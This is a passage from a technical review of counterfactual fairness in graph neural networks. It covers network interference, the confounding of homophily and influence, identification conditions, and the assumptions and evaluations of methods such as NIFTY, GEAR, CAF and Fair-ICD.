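The case is less clear if the friends' race has changed the applicant's finances, for example because other lenders avoided the area where they all live. The applicant may then really be more likely to default, and those lenders bear much of the blame. Whether the bank should correct for this depends on which causal routes we consider acceptable, as in the path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness. Ma and colleagues' criterion blocks all of these routes.

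Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to changing a whole social category also applies to changing everyone's attribute. It's hard to say what being White would mean in a society where everyone was White. Dai and colleagues' criterion compares only societies where everyone has the same attribute, while Ma and colleagues' criterion also includes many others.

### Interference

The effect of N on X in the credit example is a case of interference, in which one person's attribute affects another person's features or outcome. Dai and colleagues give the example of a borrower whose repayment depends on the experiences of friends and family.

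Most causal analysis assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, in which each person has two potential outcomes, one for each value of the treatment. With interference, a person with ten contacts could have as many as 2¹¹ = 2,048 potential outcomes, one for each combination of values among the eleven people. If only the person's own value and the number of contacts with S = 1 matter, there are still 22. The question "What would this person's score have been with S = 0?" therefore has no single answer unless we also specify everyone else's values.

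Interference also changes what a comparison between groups measures. In the credit example, the two groups' average scores differ by 20 + 40 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 40 points. This is twice the 20-point effect of changing only a person's own S, but less than the 60-point effect of changing everyone's S.

### Homophily or influence?

To measure interference, we have to separate the influence of contacts from the reasons people became contacts. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that we generally cannot do this with observational data. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. The difference matters because restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only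 if Joey influences him.

If an unrecorded taste for thrills affects both friendship and jumping, the causal diagram contains this path:

Joey jumps ← Joey's taste for thrills → friendship ← Ian's taste for thrills → Ian jumps

Friendship is a collider on this path, and an analyst who studies pairs of friends conditions on it. Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, who jump with a probability of 80%, while everyone else jumps with a probability of 10%. Nobody influences anybody, but people befriend only others of the same type. If Ian and Joey are friends, Ian will jump with a probability of 72% if Joey did and 23% if Joey did not. If they were instead two people chosen at random, their jumps would be independent.

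Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains even if the analyst also controls for Ian's past behaviour, adds a third friend or assumes linear equations. The problem disappears if the recorded features include everything through which the hidden trait affects behaviour, or everything through which it affects ties. One study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging network matched people on 46 characteristics, but an unrecorded trait could still have affected both their friendships and their decision to join the service.

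*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who then both gain weight because of their injuries. The paper says that controlling for all such traits is generally not possible without very rich data, which are expensive to collect. Friends also tend to share an environment, which is a separate source of confounding.

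Some researchers have looked for influence in one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone else. The estimated effects in the two directions still differed, and the difference was in the same direction in about 77% of the networks, because people tended to name friends with average values of the hidden trait and the trait's relationship with behaviour was not linear.

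They suggest another test that ignores ties. The analyst randomly splits the population into two halves, tries to predict one half's behaviour from the other half's earlier behaviour, and averages the results over many splits. The test avoids holding the collider fixed, but it may have very little power. It also fails if a contact's traits affect a person directly rather than through the contact's behaviour.

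A fairness analysis faces the same problem when it asks whether a contact's S affects a person's features. S is usually on record, but other reasons for the tie may not be:

contact's S → tie ← person's U → person's X

If White people with many Black contacts tend to live in poorer areas than other White people, their contacts' race will predict their credit scores even if it does not affect those scores.

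Homophily and influence together can also make S seem to affect behaviour directly. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person a fixed trait and ties mostly to others who shared it. A coin toss set each person's initial choice. At each step, one person copied a randomly chosen neighbour's choice or, very rarely, made the opposite choice. Choices soon became associated with the trait, and later in the same run the association reversed. No such association appeared in a similar network without homophily.

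The fairness criterion determines whether the trait counts as a cause here. Under Ma and colleagues' criterion, changing a person's trait can change their ties and therefore whom they copy. Dai and colleagues hold ties fixed, so in their framework changing the trait would have no effect.

### A causal model of a network

An ordinary structural causal model uses the same equation for everyone. In a network, one person may have two contacts and another fifty, so their features depend on different numbers of variables. Dai and colleagues point out that the standard rules for deriving the effects of interventions no longer apply directly, and set out conditions under which these rules can still be used.

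Their network causal model consists of a network, background factors, observed variables and structural equations. The equation for a feature X can include the attributes of everyone within k steps of person i:

xᵢ = f(sᵢ, {sⱼ : j is within k steps of i}, uᵢ)

The aim is to find P(x | do(everyone's S = s)), the distribution X would have if everyone had the same value of S. Dai and colleagues assume the causal diagram is known.

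The first step is to summarize the pattern of ties around each person as a colour, using the Weisfeiler–Lehman test. Everyone starts with the same colour. In each round, people get a new colour determined by their current colour and those of their neighbours. After one round, two people share a colour if they have the same number of ties. After two, their neighbours must also have matching numbers of ties, and so on. The final colour C describes a person's position in the network without using anyone's attributes.

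**Decomposability** is their first condition. It requires the equation for X to split into two parts:

a = g(s, c) and x = f(a, u)

The input s to the function g, written as a bold **s** in the original notation, stands for the attributes of the person and everyone within k steps. g turns these attributes and the colour c into a summary a, and the same function f then applies to everyone. In the credit example, a is −20S − 40N, and X is 700 + a + U. The condition fails if, for example, people are influenced more by a sibling than by a colleague and the data do not show which contacts are siblings and which are colleagues.

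**Graph independence**, the other condition, requires the background factor U behind X to be independent of C. It fails if an unrecorded trait, such as family wealth, gives people both more contacts and higher credit scores. Dai and colleagues also assume that the intervention does not change who is connected to whom. That is a strong assumption when S is race, which Ma and colleagues expect to influence people's social ties.

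### The identification theorem

Under these conditions, the network model reduces to an ordinary causal diagram with the arrows S → A → X and C → A, where S now stands for the attributes in a person's whole neighbourhood and A for the summary a. S and C may also be associated, for instance because members of one group have more ties. This creates a non-causal path from S to X through C, and adjusting for C blocks it:

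P(x | do(everyone's S = s)) = Σ_c P(c) P(x | everyone nearby has S = s, C = c)

For each colour, we look at people whose whole neighbourhood already has the value s, then average over the colours in the population. Suppose half the people have few ties and half have many.

| | Few ties | Many ties |
|---|---|---|
| People whose whole neighbourhood has S = 0 | 10% | 40% |
| People whose whole neighbourhood has S = 1 | 40% | 10% |
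| Good credit if the neighbourhood has S = 0 | 60% | 90% |
| Good credit if the neighbourhood has S = 1 | 50% | 60% |

Without adjustment, 84% of people in S = 0 neighbourhoods have good credit, compared with 52% in S = 1 neighbourhoods. Much of this gap arises because people with many ties have better credit and more often live in S = 0 neighbourhoods. The formula gives 75% if everyone had S = 0 and 55% if everyone had S = 1, so the effect is 20 percentage points instead of 32.

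The formula requires every colour to include some people whose whole neighbourhood has S = 0 and others whose whole neighbourhood has S = 1. If each contact independently has a 90% chance of sharing a person's group, about 35% of people with ten contacts have only contacts from their own group, compared with fewer than one in 30,000 people with 100 contacts. Colours can also be so detailed that few people share one.

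Dai and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula using the summary:

P(x | do(everyone's S = s)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_a P(x | a) P(g(s, c) = a)

People with different colours can have the same value of a, and their data can then be combined. The inner sum over a also appears in the formula for the distribution of X in the original data, averaged over the combinations of attributes and colours that occur. The intervention fixes the attributes at s and lets only the colours vary. A model that learns the inner sum from the original data can therefore calculate the effect of the intervention by changing the weights in the average.

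### Why the theorem needs graph independence

If U and C are associated, adjusting for C no longer works, because C is then a collider on a path from S to X through the hidden causes, and holding it fixed opens that path. Not adjusting for C leaves the original non-causal path open. Dai and colleagues use a result called the hedge criterion to show that no other calculation from S, C and X can identify the effect in general.

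Invented data for neighbourhoods in which everyone has the same S show why.

| S | Ties | Share of people | Good credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | many | 64% | yes |
| 0 | few | 16% | no |
| 1 | few | 16% | yes |
| 1 | many | 4% | no |

One explanation is that S and ties jointly determine credit, so that people have good credit if they have many ties and S = 0, or few ties and S = 1. If everyone had S = 0, the 68% with many ties would have good credit, and if everyone had S = 1, the 32% with few ties would.

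Another explanation is that 80% of people in each group have a hidden trait that gives them good credit regardless of S. People with the trait have many ties in one group and few in the other. Changing everyone's S while holding ties fixed would still leave 80% with good credit. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but the adjustment formula always gives the answers for the first. Graph independence rules out the second because the trait is associated with the number of ties.

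The condition does not rule out every form of homophily, however. If everyone has exactly ten ties, everyone has the same colour, so U is independent of colour. But people in a poorer area may have both lower values of U and more contacts with S = 1. Adjusting for colour then changes nothing, and the formula counts the effect of the area as an effect of S. This case has to be excluded by a separate requirement in Dai and colleagues' identification result, that C block every non-causal path from S to X.

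The conditions are hard to verify in practice. Dai and colleagues say that graph independence holds in their two real credit data sets because the ties come from different features than those used for prediction. But the same unrecorded trait, such as a person's financial discipline, could affect both groups of features.

### Estimating the effect

Dai and colleagues' estimator, MPVA, combines message passing with a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and reconstruct the data from that code. Z denotes any other features that affect X, such as age.

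1. Train a message-passing network to turn the attributes in each neighbourhood into a summary a, along with a second network that predicts X from a and Z. The data do not need to contain a, because the networks learn whatever summary helps predict X.
2. Freeze both networks and train the autoencoder. Its encoder turns each person's X, a and Z into a code v, and its decoder reconstructs X from v, a and Z.
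3. For each person, calculate a and v from the actual data. This is the abduction step, with v standing in for the background factor.
4. Set everyone's S to 1 and recalculate each person's a. This is the action step.
5. Use the decoder to generate each person's new X from the original v and Z and the new a. This is the prediction step.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with everyone's S set to 0.

To train a fair classifier, the developer applies it to both sets of generated features, calculates the difference between the average predictions, and adds this difference, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss. A larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness and less on accuracy.

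These steps follow the calculation of an individual counterfactual, but the theorem guarantees only the averages. As with worlds A and B, a person's generated X may be wrong even when the overall distribution is right. The averages are correct if v has the same distribution at every value of a and Z and the decoder is accurate. If v still carries information about S, the generated features will keep part of the influence that the intervention was supposed to change.

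The estimator also has to predict what happens in neighbourhoods where everyone has the same S. If the data contain few of these, the message-passing network must extrapolate from mixed neighbourhoods. Dai and colleagues explicitly assume that what the model has learned remains valid under the intervention.

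## How do current methods build counterfactual networks?

Ma and colleagues' criterion concerns the features and ties people would have had with other values of S, which nobody can observe. Methods therefore build a substitute. Guo and colleagues, in their survey, fit most of them into two steps. The first makes an altered copy of the data to stand in for the counterfactual network. The second trains a graph neural network to give each person nearly the same representation in the original and the copy, by minimizing

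prediction loss + β × distance between each person's two representations

where β sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The second step varies little between methods, so the main question is whether the altered copy resembles the true counterfactual.

### Flipping the attribute

NIFTY, the method in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, makes the simplest copy.

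1. Copy the data, change S and leave all other features and ties alone.
2. Make another copy with small random changes to the other features and some ties removed, so that the representations also become stable against noise.
3. Run the same graph neural network on the original and the copies. Call a person's original representation z and an altered one z̃.
4. Use a small extra model t to map each representation to the other, and measure the mismatch with the cosine distance D, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.
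5. Minimize (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × average of ½[D(t(z), z̃) + D(t(z̃), z)].

In each D term, the training algorithm treats the representation outside t as a constant. This is a common precaution to keep the model from giving everyone the same representation. The researchers set λ to 0.6.

NIFTY also limits how far S can move a representation. In each layer, it divides the weights on a person's own numbers by the largest factor by which they can stretch any input. The paper proves that flipping S then moves the representation by at most 1. This keeps the layers from magnifying the effect of S but does not remove that effect. The proof assumes the neighbours' numbers stay fixed, but in a model with two layers, a person's S reaches the neighbours in the first layer and returns to that person in the second.

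The flip assumes a causal diagram with no arrows from S to the other features or to the ties. If that assumption is wrong, the penalty can make a predictor less fair. In the red-car example with S = −1 or 1, the penalty discourages X − S, a fair predictor with no counterfactual gap. A heavy enough penalty leaves 0.5X, which doesn't change under the flip but would have differed by 1 if the driver's S had really been different.

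The assumption about ties is doubtful even in the paper's own data. The researchers built one network by connecting defendants with similar criminal records and demographics. If race affects any of these characteristics, changing a defendant's race would also change the ties.

According to Ma and colleagues, NIFTY flips everyone's attribute at once, which hides another kind of bias. Suppose a bank marks applicants down for having contacts of another race. When NIFTY flips everyone's S, applicants who differed from their contacts still differ from them, so the bank's scores stay the same and NIFTY's penalty is zero.

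### Generating features and ties

In GEAR, Ma and colleagues' method, S can affect both features and ties. Nothing causes S in its causal diagram, and a person's attributes and those of their neighbours can influence the person's features, ties and outcome. Researchers rarely know the equations behind the diagram, so GEAR learns a substitute from the data.

1. **Cut out a neighbourhood.** For each person, score everyone else with personalized PageRank, which roughly measures how often a random walk along the ties would visit them if it kept returning to that person. Keep the people with the highest scores. In the experiments a neighbourhood had 20 people, including the person at its centre.
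2. **Train an autoencoder.** An encoder gives everyone in the neighbourhood a code h. A decoder rebuilds their features and ties from the codes and the values of S.
3. **Remove S from the codes.** Train another model, the discriminator, to guess the neighbourhood's average S from the codes. The average falls into one of four ranges. Train the encoder at the same time to make the discriminator fail.
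4. **Alter S and decode.** Keep the codes, flip the central person's S and decode a new neighbourhood. Then do the same with randomly chosen values of S for the other people.
5. **Train the final model.** Penalize differences between the central person's representations in the original and altered neighbourhoods.

The autoencoder minimizes

reconstruction error + KL + β × discriminator's success

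where KL measures how far the codes are from a standard normal distribution. The final model minimizes

prediction loss + λ[(1 − λₛ) d(z, z_self) + λₛ d(z, z_neighbours)]

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z_self comes from the neighbourhood with the person's own S flipped, z_neighbours is an average over the neighbourhoods with other people's S changed, and d is a distance.

Encoding, changing S and decoding correspond to abduction, action and prediction. Dai and colleagues' MPVA works similarly but keeps the ties fixed and estimates only averages.

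GEAR's decoder can add or remove ties among the 20 people in a neighbourhood, but it cannot introduce anyone else. If race affects whom people meet, as GEAR's diagram allows, the same applicant might have had contacts from outside this group had they been of another race.

### Why an independent code can still be wrong

If nothing causes S, the true background factors are independent of it, so Ma and colleagues train the codes to be independent of S too. But many wrong codes are also independent of S. Suppose X = 2S + U, with U standard normal in both groups. The driver from the first section had S = 1 and X = 5, so U = 3, and X would have been 3 with S = 0. The table shows what three codes would generate for this driver, each with a decoder that rebuilds the original data exactly.

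| Code h | Decoder | Independent of S? | Driver's code | Generated X with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | X = h + 2S | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| U if S = 0, −U if S = 1 | X = h if S = 0, 2 − h if S = 1 | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| U + S | X = h + S | No | 4 | 4 |

The discriminator can rule out the last code, which contains information about S. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) points out that changing S in the decoder does not change the information about S already in the code.

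But the discriminator cannot rule out the second code, because U is symmetric around zero and so −U has the same distribution. The two codes therefore do equally well on every part of the autoencoder's loss, even though the second turns an unusually aggressive driver into an unusually cautious one.

With several features there are infinitely many such codes, because rotating a standard normal code leaves its distribution unchanged. An applicant with an unusually high income and ordinary savings might get a counterfactual with an ordinary income and unusually high savings. Training may favour decoders that treat the two groups alike, but the loss does not require it.

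Wrong counterfactuals can make the final model useless. If the groups are equally large and Y = U, the second code pairs each driver with someone whose outcome is the exact opposite, so the best prediction that gives both members of each pair the same value is zero for everyone.

*CLEAR* (2022), which generates counterfactuals to explain predictions about graphs, also notes that different structural causal models can generate different counterfactuals and that the data may not determine which model is right.

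GEAR can also fail if its assumption that nothing causes S is false. Suppose race has no effect on credit scores, but family wealth is associated with race and makes the average score 40 points higher in the group with S = 0. A code independent of S cannot contain this difference, so the decoder has to produce it from S and would add about 40 points to the score of everyone whose S changes from 1 to 0.

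The discriminator may also miss some of the dependence it is meant to detect, because its only target is the neighbourhood average. If between 55% and 70% of people in every neighbourhood have S = 1, all the averages fall into the same range. The codes could then reveal every person's own S without helping the discriminator.

Ma and colleagues note that researchers who know the true causal model can use it in place of the autoencoder and leave the rest of GEAR unchanged.

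### Matching with a real person

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, object that autoencoders may generate unrealistic people, since there are no observed counterfactuals to correct them. Their method, CAF, looks for substitutes among the people already in the data. It assumes this causal diagram:

S → environment → features and ties ← content → Y

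The environment consists of hidden characteristics that S determines, such as physical differences between the sexes. The content consists of hidden characteristics that determine the outcome and are unrelated to S. Researchers call a representation disentangled if it keeps such factors in separate parts.

1. Train an ordinary graph neural network to predict Y, and use its predictions as labels for people whose outcome is unknown.
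2. Divide each person's representation into two halves, c for content and e for environment.
3. For each person, find the ten people with the most similar whole representations who have the same label but the other value of S. Also find the ten most similar people with the same S but the other label.
4. Bring the person's c closer to that of the first ten people, and their e closer to that of the other ten.
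5. Predict Y from c alone.

The full loss is

prediction loss + α × invariance loss + β × sufficiency loss

The invariance loss combines the distances in step 4 with a penalty on the cosine between c and e, which is zero when the two lists are at right angles. The sufficiency loss measures how badly c and e together predict which people have ties. It discourages the model from lowering the invariance loss by discarding most of the information about a person.

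In CAF's diagram, S and Y are independent in the population. They become associated only when a model conditions on the features and ties, which are a collider.

This assumption implies that both groups have the same outcome rate, which anyone can check. It fails for the applicants in the first section, where 80% of one group would repay and only 50% of the other. It also fails whenever S affects the outcome through schooling or income, unless something else cancels the effect. When the assumption fails, a content representation that is independent of S cannot predict Y as accurately as the data allow.

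Matching people with the same label makes this worse, because a person's outcome might also have differed with another value of S. Suppose financial skill takes the values 1 to 4, equally often in both groups. A person's record equals their skill if S = 0, but discrimination lowers it by 1 if S = 1. People repay if their record is at least 3.

A borrower with S = 1 and a skill of 3 has a record of 2 and defaults. With S = 0, the same borrower would have had a record of 3 and repaid. But CAF searches for a match only among defaulters with S = 0, and the closest one by record has a skill of 2. Training then treats a skill of 3 in one group as equivalent to a skill of 2 in the other. In *Toward fair graph neural networks via real counterfactual samples*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues make the related criticism that most fair graph neural networks disregard bias in the labels.

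The search can pick misleading matches even if the diagram is right, because it compares whole representations, including the environment. Suppose men are on average 13 cm taller than women. A woman who is 175 cm tall might have been 188 cm tall as a man, but the search tends to pick men who are about 175 cm tall. Since the match has the same height, the invariance loss does not push the model to remove height from c, even though sex affects height.

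The cosine penalty doesn't solve this problem either. If x is a person's height, c = (x, 0) and e = (0, x) are at right angles but contain the same information. With close matches, the loss may therefore mostly train the model to treat people with similar records alike, which is not what counterfactual fairness requires.

### Can another person be your counterfactual?

Guo and colleagues give the example of Sarah, who has a low credit score and wonders what it would have been if she were a man. CAF uses men with similar backgrounds to answer this. But the survey by Guo and colleagues, which shares three authors with the CAF paper, stresses that counterfactual fairness compares a person only with that same person in a counterfactual world.

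In a structural causal model where S and U determine X, a man with the same U as Sarah has exactly the record she would have had as a man. In a network with interference, his contacts would also have to match the ones she would have had. The objection to CAF is therefore that it doesn't match people on U, not that it uses different people as matches. Matching on U would require estimating it first, which raises the same problem that made GEAR's autoencoder unreliable.

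Unlike an autoencoder, matching guarantees that the substitute is a person who could exist. But it offers fewer comparisons. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) points out that researchers can rerun a generative model for any values of S they choose, which they can't do with matching.

### Replacing a person's contacts

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply matching to a person's contacts. They argue that deleting ties or hiding features also removes information useful for prediction. Their method, Fair-ICD, keeps the number of ties the same but changes which people they connect.

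1. Keep every tie between people with different values of S.
2. If two tied people have the same S, replace the contact with someone who has similar features but the other S. Look for this person among the few people most similar to the contact.
3. Train a small model to predict, from a person's own features, the average features of their new contacts. This provides an estimate for people whose contacts have no good match.
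4. Add the predicted average to the person's features, and run an ordinary graph neural network.
5. Train a discriminator to recover S from the final representations, and use it to reduce the information about S that they contain.

The researchers tried this on data from the social network Pokec, with region as the sensitive attribute. People had 16.5 contacts on average, of whom 0.7 were from the other group before the replacements and 8.1 after. Of the 66,569 people, the number with no contacts in the other group fell from 46,134 to 8,183.

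The new contacts are nearly balanced on average, but the method doesn't aim for balance. If every search succeeded, all of a person's contacts would come from the other group, which would still reveal the person's own group. The average is probably near half because many contacts had no suitable match nearby.

Replacing contacts may also remove little of the information about a person's group. Neighbours reveal that group through their average features, and Fair-ICD replaces each contact with someone whose features are almost the same, so the average hardly changes. The method may therefore rely mainly on the discriminator to remove this information.

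In the network Wo and colleagues build, each person keeps their own S and features but gets new contacts, chosen because they resemble the old ones. They call this network counterfactual, but they give no causal diagram, and the network does not describe what would have happened to anyone. Their stated goal is to reduce the correlation between predictions and S, which is a statistical criterion.

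### Recovering hidden causes

None of these methods can guarantee finding the true background factors, and in a network those factors may affect both features and ties. Living in a poor area, for example, may lower an applicant's credit score and influence whom they know. In *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs*, Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2025) include such hidden confounders in their causal diagram. They use a graph autoencoder to estimate the confounders and generate counterfactual networks, then train a classifier to make consistent predictions across those networks.

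GEAR's codes also feed into both features and ties. The important difference is the prior, the distribution that the codes should follow. GEAR uses a standard normal, while Ling and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture, which consists of several bell-shaped clusters. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* describes a similar model, GraphCFF, as an extension of GEAR.

Clusters can help because they make some wrong codes detectable. Suppose 70% of drivers in both groups have a U close to −1 and 30% have one close to 1. The reversed code from the earlier table would put the larger cluster at −1 for S = 0 and at 1 for S = 1. The code would then depend on S, and no single prior would fit both groups.

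Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proved more generally what a mixture prior can recover. They study data of the form

x = f(z) + noise

where z is a hidden code from a Gaussian mixture with an unknown number of clusters. The function f is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined together, as in many common neural networks. The noise is independent of z and has a known distribution. Each row of the table adds conditions to those in the row above.

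| Conditions | What the data determine | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| f meets a weak form of the condition in the next row | The distribution of z | An invertible affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate, reflect and shift the code |
| Different codes always give different values of f(z) | The distribution of z, and f | The same |
| The parts of z are independent within each cluster, and some clusters differ suitably in their spreads | The distribution of z, and f | The order, scale and starting point of the parts |
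| The hidden variable that determines the clusters meets a further condition | Also how that variable and z are jointly distributed | The same |

The remaining ambiguity does no harm if it is the same for both groups. If the code is 10U instead of U, the decoder divides by 10, and the generated counterfactual is still right. The reversed code is harmful because it reverses U for one group and not the other.

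Kivva and colleagues' model does not contain S. If we apply their result to each group separately, each group's code could be a different transformation of U. But if U and the code each have the same distribution in both groups, the two transformations can differ only by a symmetry, meaning a transformation that leaves the distribution of U unchanged. A standard normal distribution has symmetries, such as reflections and rotations. A mixture of unequal clusters may have none, in which case both groups must have the same transformation and the counterfactuals are correct.

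This would be a considerable improvement on GEAR, but it depends on three strong assumptions. The background factors must form clusters of the right kind. They must also be independent of S, which rules out a hidden cause such as family wealth that is associated with race. Finally, a person's features must determine the code. Otherwise a person's X with S = 0 and X with S = 1 could depend on different random factors, as in Silva's example with a correlation of zero, and a mixture prior cannot show how those factors are related.

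Kivva and colleagues' result needs to be extended before it applies to networks. It concerns numerical data, but a tie between two people is either present or absent, and one person's data may depend on another's. Ling and colleagues say that the mixture prior improves identifiability, and they support this with theory and experiments.

Kivva and colleagues also warn that if a model is not identifiable, retraining it after small changes can produce a very different model. A bank could then give the same applicant a different counterfactual credit score each time it retrained its autoencoder. The bank could detect this by retraining several times and comparing the scores, but matching scores could still be wrong.

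### Changing the representation instead of the person

Later methods also separate sensitive information from the rest. *Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks* uses real and counterfactual data to separate the factors that determine the outcome from those related to S, then masks out the latter.

FairSNR, a 2026 method from *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, works directly on the model's internal representations. It trains the model to find representations that are necessary for a prediction, so that they contain only essential features, and sufficient for it, so that the model does not also need S. During training, one part of the system alters the representations in the ways most likely to change the prediction, and the model learns to withstand these alterations.

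Researchers can change an internal representation and observe exactly what the model does, so this kind of counterfactual involves less guesswork. But it describes the model, not the applicant. A classifier can give the same output after every such change and still use an income that would have been higher if the applicant had been White.

All of these methods also need the value of S for enough people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, consider this requirement unrealistic because users have different privacy preferences.

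The table compares the assumptions of the methods that alter the data.

| Method | Can S affect other features? | Can S affect ties? | What else must hold for the substitute to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | No | No | Nothing, because only S changes |
| GEAR | Yes | Yes, within a fixed neighbourhood | Nothing causes S, and the code matches the true background factors in the same way in both groups |
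| CAF | Yes, through the environment | Yes, through the environment | S and Y are independent in the population, and similar people with the same label share the same content |
| Fair-ICD | No diagram given | No diagram given | People with similar features can replace one another as contacts |
| Ling and colleagues' model | Yes | Yes | The data and the mixture prior together determine the hidden confounders |

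## How well do the methods do where the truth is known?

Researchers can check a counterfactual network directly only if they generated the original one. They can then keep everyone's background factors fixed, change S, rerun the equations and compare the predictions. With data about real people, they need another model to stand in for the truth.

### Three measures of unfairness

The simplest measure, which Dong and colleagues call the Unfairness Score, is the share of people whose predicted label changes when only S changes in their records. As with NIFTY's criterion, any model that doesn't receive S passes automatically.

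Ma and colleagues create versions of the network in which nobody, a random half of the people, or everybody has S = 1, and generate new features and ties for each version to reflect the values of S. The flip rate is the average share of people whose predicted label changes.

Dai and colleagues measure how far a model misses their own criterion by comparing its average prediction when everyone has S = 1 with its average when everyone has S = 0. Suppose changing everyone from 0 to 1 would take loans away from 30 of 100 applicants and give loans to 20 others. The averages differ by only 0.10, although half of the decisions have flipped. A large difference between the averages means that many decisions have flipped, but many can also flip when the difference is zero.

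A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect score on all three measures, so the scores mean little unless they are read alongside the model's accuracy.

### GEAR on a synthetic network

Ma and colleagues tested GEAR, which generates counterfactual features and ties with an autoencoder, on 2,000 invented people. Each person has S = 1 with a probability of 0.4 and a background factor U made up of 50 independent standard normal numbers. The other equations are

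Xᵢ = 25 of the 50 numbers in Uᵢ + Sᵢv

P(i and j have a tie) = σ(cos(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) + 0.01 × [Sᵢ = Sⱼ])

Yᵢ = 1 if w·Uᵢ + 0.5 × (average S of i and i's contacts) is above its mean

Here v and w are lists of random weights, cos measures how similar two people's background factors are, and the square bracket is 1 if the two people have the same S and 0 otherwise. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

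The table compares GEAR with two ordinary graph neural networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, and with other fairness methods. FairGNN and C-ENC train a model so that a discriminator cannot guess S from the model's representations. NIFTY penalizes changes in the representations when S flips and everything else stays fixed. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

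| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| GraphSAGE | 71.2% | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| FairGNN | 66.8% | 0.042 | 0.678 |
| C-ENC | 66.5% | 0.048 | 0.633 |
| NIFTY with GCN | 61.8% | 0.199 | 0.208 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 66.4% | 0.048 | 0.147 |
| GEAR | 71.8% | 0.064 | 0.002 |

GEAR's predictions flipped for 2 people in 1,000, compared with 101 for GCN, but its parity gap was no smaller than GCN's. FairGNN had the smallest parity gap but the highest flip rate. More than half of its predictions flipped, whereas replacing every prediction with a new coin toss would flip only half. FairGNN's predictions therefore depended on S more than comparing the two groups would suggest, which is the weakness of parity that Silva described.

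GEAR's parity gap of 0.064 is weak evidence of any real difference between the groups. U is independent of S in these equations, so a predictor that never responds to S must satisfy parity in a large enough population. But Ma and colleagues tested on only a fifth of the people, about 400. In a sample of that size, a predictor that ignores S and approves half of the people would show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance. Most of the other gaps in the column are also weak evidence, and only NIFTY with GCN has a gap clearly larger than chance would explain.

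The equations also make the task fairly easy. If the weights in w are standard normal, w·U has a standard deviation of about 7. Changing everyone's S would move the total by only 0.5 and change the outcome for about 3% of people. As in the red-car example, S affects the features but hardly affects the outcome, so a fair predictor loses almost no accuracy.

S also has very little influence on ties. Having the same S raises the probability of a tie from about 50% to 50.25%, so the test is weak evidence of whether GEAR can reconstruct the ties people would have had with a different S. The equations also cannot fully describe how the network was generated, because they would give each person about 1,000 contacts, but the network has only 4,120 ties, or about four per person. Of these ties, 58% connect people with the same S, compared with the 52% expected by chance.

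Ma and colleagues also tested four variants of GEAR. The worst had a flip rate of 0.012, far below those of the other methods. Most of GEAR's advantage may therefore come from parts that all the variants share rather than from its full set of counterfactuals.

### When another model supplies the truth

Nobody knows the true equations for the two real data sets in the same paper. One contains US defendants released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the other contains credit card users, with age. Ma and colleagues therefore fitted a simple causal model to each and treated its output as the truth. It moves each person's features by the difference between the group averages:

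X′ = X + (average in the other group) − (average in the person's own group)

Under the additive assumption, the model would count differences due to family wealth as effects of race, as GEAR's autoencoder does. The assumption also gives impossible values for yes-or-no features. If 30% of one group and 50% of the other have a feature, a person in the first group without it moves from 0 to 0.2.

The model then draws new ties with a formula like the one for the synthetic network, using the similarity of people's new features and a fitted weight γ for having the same S. For two people with different S, the formula doesn't use γ, and the probability of a tie is at least 27%. The bail data contain 18,876 defendants, about half in each racial group, so the formula would give everyone more than 2,500 contacts in the other group, but the actual average is 34 contacts in total. As with the synthetic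 network, the published formula must leave out a step.

Under these counterfactuals, GEAR had a flip rate of 0.003 on the bail data, compared with 0.088 for GraphSAGE and 0.013 for NIFTY with GraphSAGE. On the credit data, the rates were 0.001, 0.062 and 0.004. These figures measure how stable GEAR's predictions are under counterfactuals estimated by a second model. That is a better test than using only GEAR's own counterfactuals, but both models assume that nothing causes S, and the score would not reveal an error they share. Ma and colleagues report generally consistent results with other causal models, but they published figures for only one. Valério and colleagues found in their audits of separate individuals that the assumed diagram can change the score considerably.

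The rival methods' results also depend heavily on the test. FairGNN flipped 68% of predictions on the synthetic network but only 4% on the bail data, where GCN flipped 13%.

### CAF on data that fit its assumptions

CAF uses similar people from the data as substitutes for a person's counterfactual. Guo and colleagues tested it on 2,000 simulated people, drawing S and Y independently of each other. Each person has environment characteristics centred on S and content characteristics centred on Y. Both affect the person's features, and people with similar characteristics tend to have ties. Guo and colleagues obtained exact counterfactuals by changing S and rerunning the process with the same random noise.

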